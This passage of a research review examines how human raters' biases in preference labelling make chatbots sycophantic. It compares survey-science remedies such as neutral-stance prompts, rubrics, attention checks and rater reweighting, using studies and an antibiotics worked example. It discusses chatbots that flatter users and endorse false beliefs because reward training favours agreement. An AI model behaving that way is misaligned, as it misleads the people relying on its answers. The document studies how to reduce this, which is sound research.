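| Raters' biases | More time, more knowledge or a different question for raters judging the same answers | None of the studies described so far carried this through to trained models |
| Pretraining and SFT | Different examples before preference training | Much sycophancy is present by then, and Wei and colleagues reduced it with new examples |
| Pleased users | Removing the thumbs data from the reward | OpenAI withdrew the whole update, so it didn't isolate the clicks |
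| Test scoring | A penalty for wrong answers | Kalai and colleagues offer a theoretical argument |
| Models that write or judge the answers | Different writers or judges for the same prompts | Blank and colleagues swapped which model's answers were preferred, and sycophancy nearly vanished |

The evidence is strongest for causes other than rater bias, partly because those causes are easier to study. Anyone can test a published base model or retrain an open model on different answers. Testing for rater bias requires paying people to label the same data under different conditions.

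Stage-by-stage studies also depend on developers publishing intermediate versions of their models, and few do. These results come mostly from open models far smaller than the leading chatbots of late 2026. They don't establish how sycophantic those chatbots are, or which stage made them sycophantic.

Researchers could take one SFT model and a fixed set of answer pairs, randomly assign raters either one or ten minutes per pair, and train a copy of the model on each group's labels. If the copy trained on hurried labels endorsed more false beliefs, raters' lack of effort would be a cause, however sycophantic the starting model was. If the two copies behaved alike, hurry would not explain their sycophancy, but both groups of raters might still prefer courteous answers or fail to recognise errors. Researchers could test those possibilities by varying what raters know and what question they are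 asked.

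## Changing the question raters are asked

Survey researchers who find a response bias often start by changing the questionnaire, since rewriting a question is cheaper than finding better respondents. Most of their remedies have a counterpart in preference labelling. But a remedy reduces sycophancy only if it reduces the advantage of answers that agree with the user, so one that corrects a well-known survey bias may leave the trained model just as sycophantic.

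### Asking directly instead of asking for agreement

An agree-disagree question might ask a respondent how far she agrees that her health is excellent, while an item-specific question asks her to rate her health from excellent to bad. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, explain that the agree-disagree format adds a step, because the respondent must judge her health and then translate that judgement into a degree of agreement. The translation can be ambiguous, since someone who disagrees that she is "generally a happy person" may be unhappy or may be happy all the time.

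They compared the formats in the European Social Survey, where people answered questions on the same topic in two formats about an hour apart. They used the correlations between answers to estimate each question's quality, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's opinions rather than from random error or the format. The table gives averages for 14 countries.

| What doctors do | Item-specific question | Agree that they "usually" do it | Agree that they "rarely" do it |
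|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Discuss a treatment before deciding on it | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The item-specific format was much better for two of the questions but not for the one about hiding the truth. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know what their doctors kept from them.

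*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), however, found that item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid than agree-disagree questions, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. It compared the two formats in the 2012 American National Election Study, using questions about whether people feel they can influence politics.

This dispute matters little for RLHF, because a rater who compares two answers already makes a direct choice. The remedy could still help where raters approve or reject a single answer. "Is this answer correct?" could become "How many false statements does this answer contain?", with "none", "one" and "several" as options. Raters could then no longer just say yes, but Chloe still couldn't count the false statements, because she knows nothing about antibiotics. Like the respondents who were asked what doctors hide, she lacks the knowledge to answer the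 question in any format.

### Shuffling the answers

The order of the options can also affect what people choose, as Pew Research Center warns in its guidance on writing questions. Survey researchers therefore randomise the order, and many developers do the same with chatbot answers. For example, the AI company Cohere shuffled the answers its raters compared, according to its model report *Command A* (2025).

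Suppose a rater reads both answers 80% of the time and then prefers the one that agrees with the user in 60% of cases. The rest of the time she clicks on the left. If the agreeing answer is always on the left, it wins

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

or 68% of comparisons. If it is always on the right, it wins 48%. With random placement it wins 58%, which is close to her real preference. Shuffling has turned a side bias into harmless noise, but it has done nothing about her preference for agreement.

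Raters may differ a good deal in their side bias. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements about aesthetic quality, individual raters chose option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. The rater at 70% strongly favoured one side if the researchers placed the options at random, but may have had no side bias if the better option was more often A.

AI judges have this bias too. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), three commercial models judged 27,734 shuffled pairs of answers from public preference datasets. GPT-5.1 chose the second answer 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. A judge would reach 61.2% if it picked the second answer automatically in 22% of cases and had no side bias in the rest. The answer people had preferred came second almost exactly 50%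 of the time, but this doesn't show whether people had the bias, because the researchers shuffled the pairs after people had chosen.

A developer can have an AI judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and discard the verdicts that change. This is harder with human raters, who may remember the pair and must be paid twice. Swapping the order does not filter out a bias toward flattery, because a judge with that bias will choose the flattering answer in both orders.

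### The same answers without the user's opinion

Survey researchers measure acquiescence by reversing the statement, as in the "usually" and "rarely" versions of the questions about doctors. The equivalent test for sycophancy would reverse the user's stance and keep the two answers the same.

Suppose raters choose between two answers, one saying that antibiotics help to clear up a cold and the other saying that they do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. Some raters see these answers after a message in which the user says she believes antibiotics work, and others see them after a message that only asks whether they work. The answers have to make sense after either message, so they can't congratulate the user or refer to her opinion. If raters choose the false answer 60% of the time when the user states her belief and 45% of the time when she doesn't, stating the belief has raised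 that answer's share by 15 percentage points.

The comparison separates two problems that a single preference label combines. The 45% who choose the false answer when the user takes no stance are mistaken about medicine, or like something else about the answer. The user's stance adds only the other 15 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the false answer's reward minus the true one's is +0.41 with the stance and −0.20 without it, so in this example adding the stance changes which answer training would favour.

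A third version, in which the user doubts that antibiotics work, helps show why raters choose as they do. Ana believes antibiotics work, Ben, the pharmacist, wants to be kind, and Chloe believes the user.

| Rater | User believes in antibiotics | User gives no opinion | User doubts antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (self-agreement) | False answer | False answer | False answer |
| Ben (courtesy) | False answer | True answer | True answer |
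| Chloe (trust in the user) | False answer | Either | True answer |

All three give the same label in the ordinary version, but their labels differ once the stance changes. Real raters would be less consistent, so researchers would have to compare groups. Detecting a 15-point difference with 80% probability takes about 170 independent labels per version, a small number for preference data.

Developers could also use the neutral version as a remedy by collecting the label without the stance and then attaching it to the prompt that includes the stance. A reward model would then be trained on data in which the same answer is preferred whatever the user believes. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they trained models on claims whose truth didn't depend on the user's opinion.

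This would work best for questions of fact. When a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, her preference is part of the request, and removing it would make the label useless. When a user asks about a quarrel between friends, it may be impossible to separate her opinion of what happened from her account of it. Even in the antibiotics example, a good answer should respond to the user's experience that her colds cleared up within a week, and raters who saw only the neutral version couldn't judge whether the answer did so tactfully.

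None of the experiments with raters described so far showed people the same two answers with and without the user's stance. Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions came close, but the user in it always held the false belief. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a related check, in which raters judge equivalent items in different wordings, to find preferences that raters make up on the spot. Such preferences should change with the wording. Reversing the user's stance changes more than the wording, but the same principle applies, that raters' judgement of the answers should not change because of something that has no bearing on their quality.

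Reversing a survey statement can make it a worse question. In the questions about doctors, the "rarely" statements were of much lower quality than the "usually" statements for all three topics. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) tested scales that balance statements in both directions. Across 160 tests, acquiescence could badly distort the relationship between two attitudes, and even make a positive relationship look negative. Reversing some statements did not resolve this, because the estimates also depended on which scale and statistical model the researchers chose. Reversing a user's stance can cause a similar problem if it also makes the user sound better informed, because raters may respond to how informed the user sounds instead of to the stance.

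### One judgement per screen

Questionnaires often ask people to tick every item in a list that applies to them, but they can instead ask a separate yes-or-no question about each item. In 2018, Pew Research Center randomly assigned 4,581 American adults to one format or the other and asked whether they or their close family had been through events such as losing a home to foreclosure. Eckman and colleagues cite this experiment among the evidence that separate questions produce better data, because people consider each item instead of ticking one or two and moving on. However, a series of yes-or-no questions can encourage acquiescence.

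Kern and colleagues tested whether this advice applies to labelling. They had workers judge the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language in five layouts, randomly assigning each worker to one layout. They then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. The table gives the models' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on tweets with and without the label, so guessing would score 50%.

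| Layout | Flagged as offensive | Flagged as hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
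| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Workers flagged the fewest tweets when both labels were on one screen, as the survey research would predict. The model trained on those labels was also the worst at predicting offensive language, both on test labels from all five layouts combined and on those from each layout separately. For hate speech, however, it beat one of the four other models.

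These results show that the layout affects the labels and the trained model. They don't show that more flags are better, because Kern and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with and considered the tweets' original labels no more trustworthy than their own. A model can also become more predictable without becoming more accurate if workers using one layout all make the same mistake.

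Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Preference interfaces often work similarly. Cohere's raters, for example, could mark common faults in each answer before choosing between the answers. When marking faults is optional, an unmarked answer may have no faults, or the rater may not have checked. A required question, such as "Does this answer contain a false statement?", would make the check harder to skip, though some raters would respond without checking.

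The order of separate questions matters as well. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, a 2022 study by Beck and others, included an earlier version of the tweet experiment. According to Kern and colleagues, workers in that study flagged 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. A rater who has just chosen the congratulatory answer may similarly be reluctant to report that it is false. Asking about accuracy first would avoid this, and might also make her choose more carefully. But the tweet experiments didn't ask workers to choose between two answers, so they can't show how large either effect would be.

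### Ties and "don't know"

Survey researchers have long disagreed about offering a "don't know" option. Some think it encourages people to avoid thinking, while others think it is a valid answer and that forcing people to invent an opinion makes the data worse. *Dismissing “Don’t Know” Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items* (2022) takes the second view. It argues that people who say they don't know the size of a risk probably don't know it, and that researchers who exclude this answer may get misleading results.

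The option could make a large difference to a reward model. In the earlier example, careful raters choose the agreeing answer 30% of the time, while the 40% of raters who can't or don't judge the content choose it 90% of the time. The table shows what happens if that 40% can do something else.

| What the other 40% of raters do | Agreeing answer's share |
|---|---|
| Follow the cue, because they must choose | 54% |
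| Declare a tie, which counts as half a win for each answer | 38% |
| Say "don't know", and the developer drops the label | 30% |

But the option helps only if raters use it, and in the 2022 tweet study fewer than 3% of those offered it did. If 3% of all raters abstained in this example, the agreeing answer would still win about 53% of the remaining comparisons.

The option to mark uncertainty may be more useful as information about the prompts. Eckman and colleagues describe a study by Bassignana and Plank, who let labellers mark their decisions as uncertain when identifying relationships between things mentioned in a text. Labellers were uncertain more often about some kinds of text, and the trained model performed worse on the same kinds. A developer could look for topics where raters are often uncertain and send prompts on those topics to experts.

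Preference interfaces offer a tie more often than a "don't know", but a tie means that the answers are about equally good. Chloe doesn't think that, since she can see that the answers contradict each other, but she has no better option if she wants to avoid guessing. Raters also vary widely in how often they use ties. In the study of aesthetic quality, they declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The researchers conclude that too many ties hide real differences in quality.

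Another option is to let raters mark a preference as slight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use stored information about a user, had people compare answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of cases. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test models.

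Keeping only strong preferences would remove some of Chloe's guesses, but it could make sycophancy worse. A strong preference suggests that the rater would choose the same way again, not that she is right. Ana may be quite sure that antibiotics work, and a user may strongly prefer an answer that compliments them.

### Scoring accuracy separately from style

In an ordinary comparison, a rater has to weigh accuracy against warmth and report only the result. If she scored accuracy and warmth separately, the developer could decide how much each should count. She might give answer A, the correction, 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, and answer B, the congratulatory one, 1 for accuracy and 5 for warmth. If accuracy counts for 70% and warmth for 30%, A scores 4.4 and B scores 2.2.

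This works only if she judges accuracy independently of warmth. A halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of specific qualities, would undermine it. If she likes B and therefore gives it 3 for accuracy and A only 4, A scores 3.7 and B scores 3.6. The accuracy score then mostly reflects her general preference.

Researchers sometimes try to prevent this by telling raters to judge each question separately. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students were asked on the same page which of two answers looked more human and which they preferred, and were told to treat these as separate judgements. This may not be enough, since a similar instruction did not stop workers in Hosking and colleagues' study from reporting more factual errors in misplaced answers.

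If a different group of raters scored accuracy, their scores would not be influenced by a preference they had already given. The answer's tone could still influence them, since Hosking and colleagues used separate groups and their error-checkers still missed more errors in assertive answers. A stronger version would give the checkers a plain list of the answer's claims, without the user's message or any compliments in the answer. They could then judge a claim such as "antibiotics shorten colds" on its own, although someone would first have to extract the claims correctly.

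A rubric is a more elaborate form of separate scoring, a checklist that awards or subtracts points for specific features. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics against simple comparisons on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of each document. Fifty-one practising lawyers then either compared two versions or scored each version with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task.

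| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Better version came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

(The first row counts a tie between two rubric scores as half a win. For the second row, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task.)

The lawyers recovered the intended ranking much better by comparing versions than by using the rubrics, and comparing took less than half the time. One reason is that most rubric items didn't distinguish between the versions. When Yang and colleagues compared two versions on a single item, about three quarters of the results were ties.

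However, the better versions tended to be longer. Lawyers returned to judge 300 more pairs, in which the researchers had rewritten the worse version to reverse which was longer. The researchers estimated from these judgments that length was associated with about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. If that share applied to the overall accuracy of 66.9%, lawyers comparing two versions of equal length would pick the better one only about 56% of the time, little more than the rubrics achieved. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it. Length may also be part of quality in legal work, where a good document covers more exceptions. But lawyers may have compared so quickly partly because they could see at a glance which document was longer.

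A method should not be judged only by how well it recovers an expected ranking. In JudgmentBench, the cue that was easiest to judge usually pointed to the better document, so following it improved the result. But in the antibiotics example, the warmer answer is the worse one, so the same quick method would make the result worse.

The experiment doesn't show how well a rubric would detect sycophancy, because no user had stated a belief. A rubric for that purpose could include an item such as "tells the user that antibiotics do not work on colds". Someone would have to identify the false belief beforehand, but a rater like Chloe could then check the item without medical knowledge. Rubrics also record why an answer won, which a simple comparison does not, so a developer could see whether B was winning despite a low accuracy score.

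### Rewording the question and training the rater

The easiest remedy is to ask raters a more precise question than which answer is better or more helpful. For instance, asking which AI they want to keep talking to may favour flattery more than asking which one gave the most useful advice.

Eckman and colleagues recommend applying survey researchers' rules to the questions raters are asked. Questions should require no more than an eighth-grade reading level. They should also include any definitions, because few people click on a link to read one. Three questions in the interface OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, put extra information behind links or pop-ups. Survey researchers also test questions on a few people first to see how they interpret them. Before any labelling begins, such a test could reveal that raters understand "helpful" in different ways. Eckman and colleagues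 knew of no research on whether simpler wording improves labels.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests whether developers can change how people choose without changing what they value. Participants learned a simple computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared short stretches of two routes.

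There are two sensible ways to compare two stretches of play. One is to add up the points earned in each, and the other is to measure how far each departs from the best possible play, which is called regret. A vehicle that drives away from the goal to pick up a coin may earn more points in the next few moves and still have high regret.

In one experiment, the researchers displayed either the points or the regret beside each route. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two and had them practise. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to count points, and which path "reflects better decision-making" to encourage them to consider regret. They also repeated the training experiment with a new game to see whether people would apply what they had learned.

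| Change | People per group | Choices moved towards points | Choices moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figures | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, not significant |

Training people to use regret worked in the game they had practised on but did not carry over to a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired people, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people also already chose largely by regret, so there was less room for improvement. Developers who give raters demanding training risk tiring them before they begin, which could bring back the shortcuts the training was meant to prevent.

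A new question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. The only significant effect was to make their choices fit regret better, which the researchers had intended a different question to do.

Labels that followed the intended rule more closely did not always produce a better reward model. People trained to count points did so reliably in the original game, but the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor play. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of inferring the underlying rewards from that kind of choice. In the new game, training people to use regret improved the learned rewards even though it did not significantly change how well their choices fitted regret overall.

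This task is quite different from judging chatbots. The researchers taught participants the value of each coin and move, so they could work out which route was better by points or by regret. Chatbot raters have no set values for accuracy and warmth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between points and regret. The experiment also didn't test courtesy, since participants were judging a vehicle's route.

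For the antibiotics example, the question might be "Which answer leaves the user with a more accurate understanding of colds?" This should help most with Ben, who knows the truth and chose B to be kind. He could now ignore kindness, or reward it only when the answers are equally accurate. The question would do little for Ana, who believes B is accurate, or for Chloe, who can't tell which answer is more accurate.

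Telling raters what their labels are for might have a similar effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people who believed their responses would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have. Ben might then choose the correction because he doesn't want a chatbot to mislead thousands of other patients. But Ana might feel just as responsible for teaching it that antibiotics cure colds.

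## Checking raters and correcting their data

A well-worded question does little good if people don't read it, so survey researchers also check how people answer. They then warn or exclude those who seem careless, or give their answers less weight. Developers can do the same with raters. But most of these checks look for a lack of effort, so they would miss Ben, the pharmacist who reads both answers carefully and prefers a kind one to a true one.

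### Catching careless raters

The simplest check is a trap question, which tells people what to answer, such as "Choose yellow below." Anyone who isn't reading will probably miss the instruction. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues wrote that they had not seen such questions in labelling tasks, but some projects now use them. For *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of artificial dialogues about violence against women and girls, raters had to find and flag a particular line. Those who failed more than two of these checks could be excluded.

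Questions with known answers test raters' judgement as well as their reading. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, included answers written to deserve low ratings. It removed raters who repeatedly failed to rate these answers low and had other people redo their work. In the final data, raters were right on over 97% of these checks. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which modelled how long people take to select and rank words, excluded anyone who got even one known-answer question wrong.

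These checks may catch very few people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that only 4 of 424 raters failed, but a recruitment platform had already screened the pool the raters came from. In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025), a study of questionnaire items, 32 of 339 people failed checks that included repeated questions. A low failure rate could mean that the raters were careful or that the checks were easy.

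Checks also raise false alarms. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a psychological study, one trap question flagged 41 people. Thirty-three had left it blank, apparently because the software had failed to require an answer. The other eight chose a wrong option but wrote coherent answers elsewhere, so the researchers kept their data.

Developers can also record how long each comparison takes. If the time is very short, the rater can't have read both answers, but a long time doesn't mean she was careful. In a test reported in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), people who had passed every attention check were less likely to be right on the questions that took them longer, presumably because those were harder. Outsiders can rarely examine such patterns in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available datasets usually lack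 records of time on task and breaks, and may not identify raters reliably.

Survey software can warn people who click too fast. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which such warnings slowed respondents down without making them quit early. A warning may improve a rater's later labels, which exclusion would discard. But slowing down would not help Chloe, because she lacks knowledge of antibiotics.

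| Check | Whom it catches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trap question | A rater who isn't reading | One who reads but judges by warmth |
| Known answer | One who overlooks obvious errors | One who accepts plausible errors |
| Response time | One who can't have read the answers | One who skims slowly or leaves the desk |
| Repeated comparison | One who clicks at random | One who follows the same cue each time |

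Ben passes all four checks because he reads the instructions, notices obvious errors, takes his time, and would choose the congratulatory answer again next week. The known-answer checks described above used questions that any attentive person should get right. Such a question would catch Ben only if it made him choose between flattery and accuracy, as the antibiotics example does. A developer could mix in a few pairs like that one, with the correction as the right choice, to find out which raters choose kindness over accuracy.

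### Choosing again three days later

Repeating a comparison can reveal unstable preferences that a trap question misses, because a rater may read carefully and still have no settled opinion. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters made the same choice 68% of the time. They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (59%), but with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

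At least two accounts fit the overall figure. Each rater might lean towards one answer and choose it 80% of the time, in which case her two choices match in

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

or 68% of comparisons. Or raters might have a fixed opinion on 36% of the pairs and flip a coin on the rest:

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

In the first case every label carries some information, while in the second most labels are non-attitudes, answers from people with no opinion. A third session would not show which case is true, because both predict that raters will make the same choice all three times in 52% of comparisons.

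Ratings don't necessarily change drastically over longer gaps. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated some images again after six months. Agreement was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and most changes were a single step on the scale. However, this result comes from only one rater, who was scoring images.

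### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. They used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the usual change in a rater's scores.

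By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% of those in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. An appendix gives a PRISM rate of about 55%, based on a far larger set of pairs, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. Even the lower rate probably overstates the instability, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer from the chatbot. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer more.

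To exclude such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. They sorted these into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: she forms one on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
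| Measurement artifact: she misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference: she has a real opinion, but an unsettled one | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with the user about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each type of response differently. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where raters construct preferences, fix the task where it confuses people, and train on genuine preferences.

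The 57% is a share of the 44 inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, and don't say how many identical repeats received similar scores. They also classified the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could hold one about greetings and thanks, so they counted all 18 inconsistencies of that kind as non-attitudes. But a rater might give a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and 50 another day because there is nothing to praise. She would then have an opinion about the greeting but no fixed way of using the scale. Asking raters to compare two answers would avoid that particular problem.

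Only the insurrection example, in which the chatbot endorsed a user's political opinion, resembles sycophancy. Two scores from one rater aren't enough to tell whether people reward such agreement.

Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so the researchers compared raters' scores on three pairs of differently worded requests that one researcher had judged equivalent. Of these paired scores, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request. A rater might reasonably see different dangers in two requests that the researcher considered equivalent, but a gap of 100 points is hard to explain that way. Ghafouri and colleagues add that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so screening for inattention would not have removed them.

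### Removing inconsistent raters

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The filter used an inconsistency ratio rather than repeated ratings. This ratio divides the variance of a rater's scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores.

Suppose two raters each score five requests about privacy, and that random sets of their scores have a variance of 800. The first rater gives 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90. Her variance is 14, and dividing it by 800 gives a ratio of about 0.02, so she counts as very consistent. The second gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Her variance is 800 and her ratio is 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as no more structured than random grouping. But if the five requests do range from harmless to dangerous, the second rater is the more discerning one.

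Raters with below-median ratios scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the others. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts and panels of inconsistent raters on 11. The researchers don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. If that figure combines both counts and no prompt appears in both, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts. Panels drawn from a random half of the raters would also reverse some close verdicts, but the researchers don't report how many.

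The raters who remained after filtering were stricter, so the filter changed whose opinions counted. The data contain no correct harm scores, so they can't show whether the remaining ratings were better. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether doing so would help. Developers also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters beforehand, because age, education, politics and the other measured traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

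### When filtering makes a bias stronger

Removing raters who click at random strengthens whatever preference the remaining raters show on average, even if that preference is a bias toward agreement. Suppose raters compare two answers about antibiotics, one of which agrees with the user. Careful raters make up 40% of the group and choose the agreeing answer 30% of the time, another 30% click at random, and the remaining 30% look for agreement and choose that answer 90% of the time. Removing the random clickers raises the agreeing answer's share of the labels from 54% to about 56%.

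| Raters kept | Agreeing answer wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54% | +0.16 |
| Everyone except random clickers | 56% | +0.23 |
| Careful raters only | 30% | −0.85 |

Filtering out all random clicking therefore increases the reward for agreement. Reversing it requires removing the raters who look for agreement, but these raters pay attention and do not click at random.

A repeat test could remove the wrong people. Someone who picks the agreeing answer 90% of the time makes the same choice twice in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If each careful rater wavers and picks it 30% of the time, she repeats her choice in only 58% of cases. A 70% cut-off would then keep only the raters who look for agreement. If careful raters disagree but each has a fixed opinion, they all pass. A developer who sees only how often careful raters pick the agreeing answer on average can't tell which situation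 applies.

Filtering by agreement with other raters carries a different risk, because it treats an unusual opinion as an error. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one rater who agreed with the other five less than those five agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.56). Most of the disagreements among the remaining five were about whether to declare a tie. The excluded rater may have been careless, or may have had a different idea of when two answers are equally good.

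Quality control can also change which groups the raters represent. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that raters over 55 for the Community Alignment dataset struggled with the software and needed help by live video call, and that their labels were often late or incomplete. A strict rule about speed or completeness would have removed many of them. All raters had to know basic English, partly so that auditors could read their explanations. This requirement may have made it harder to recruit less educated people in some countries.

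### Correcting labels with statistics

Instead of discarding a rater, a developer can give her labels less weight. One method adds a reliability, c, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × d))

where d is again the difference in rewards. If d is 0.8, a rater with a reliability of 1 picks A 69% of the time, one with 0.25 picks it 55% of the time, and one with 0 flips a coin. The developer estimates each rater's reliability together with the rewards, from how well her choices fit the overall pattern.

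Estimating each rater's reliability handles noise well, but under this method any rater with positive reliability is still more likely to prefer the better answer. If most raters favour flattery, the best fit gives flattering answers a higher reward, and a pharmacist who keeps choosing answers that correct the user looks unreliable. A model could allow for several kinds of rater, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot identify the hidden mix of preferences. Identifying the mix requires rankings of three or more answers.

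Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a more general limit. Xing divides each choice into three parts:

log-odds of choosing an answer = default + attention × true difference

The true difference between answers is the difference a rater would see after considering everything relevant. Attention is how strongly that difference affects her choice, and the default is anything else that makes her favor an answer, such as its position or tone.

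Suppose the congratulatory answer B beats the correction A in 60% of comparisons, so the log-odds of choosing B are 0.41. Perhaps B really is better by 0.41 and raters pay full attention. Or perhaps A is better by 1, attention is only 0.3, and raters have a default of 0.71 towards agreement:

0.71 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.41

Both explanations predict exactly the same choices. Collecting more labels would measure the 0.41 more precisely without showing which is right.

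Testing how well the data fit the Bradley–Terry model may also miss the problem. If attention is constant and raters give every flattering answer the same bonus, their choices fit the model perfectly and the bonus becomes part of the reward. Uneven attention can worsen the fit, because log-odds then no longer add up across comparisons. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds did not fit any set of rewards, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone (p = 0.008). Xing cautions that mixing different voters and prompts could also cause this.

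A correction therefore needs information from outside the choices. Xing suggests response times as one source. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge instead. Their formula has the same form as the one for reliability, but the multiplier, which they call rationality, varies from label to label:

rationality = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (t − D)))

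D is the judge's estimate of the chance that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, t is a threshold, and s controls how sharply rationality falls as D passes t. With t = 0.5 and s = 10, a D of 0.2 gives a rationality of 0.95, and a D of 0.8 gives 0.05.

The correction can reverse which answer ranks higher. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3, about 1.1. If the judge assigns a D of 0.8 to the three biased choices and 0.2 to the correct one, the correct answer leads by about 2.6.

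Horter and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 questions designed to trigger reasoning errors, such as relying too heavily on the first number mentioned. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly before training on these preferences. Afterward, it answered about 1.7% correctly when the training used any fixed rationality value, and 67.6% when it used the variable version. The variable version also did better on a second dataset, but that dataset had only 21 test questions.

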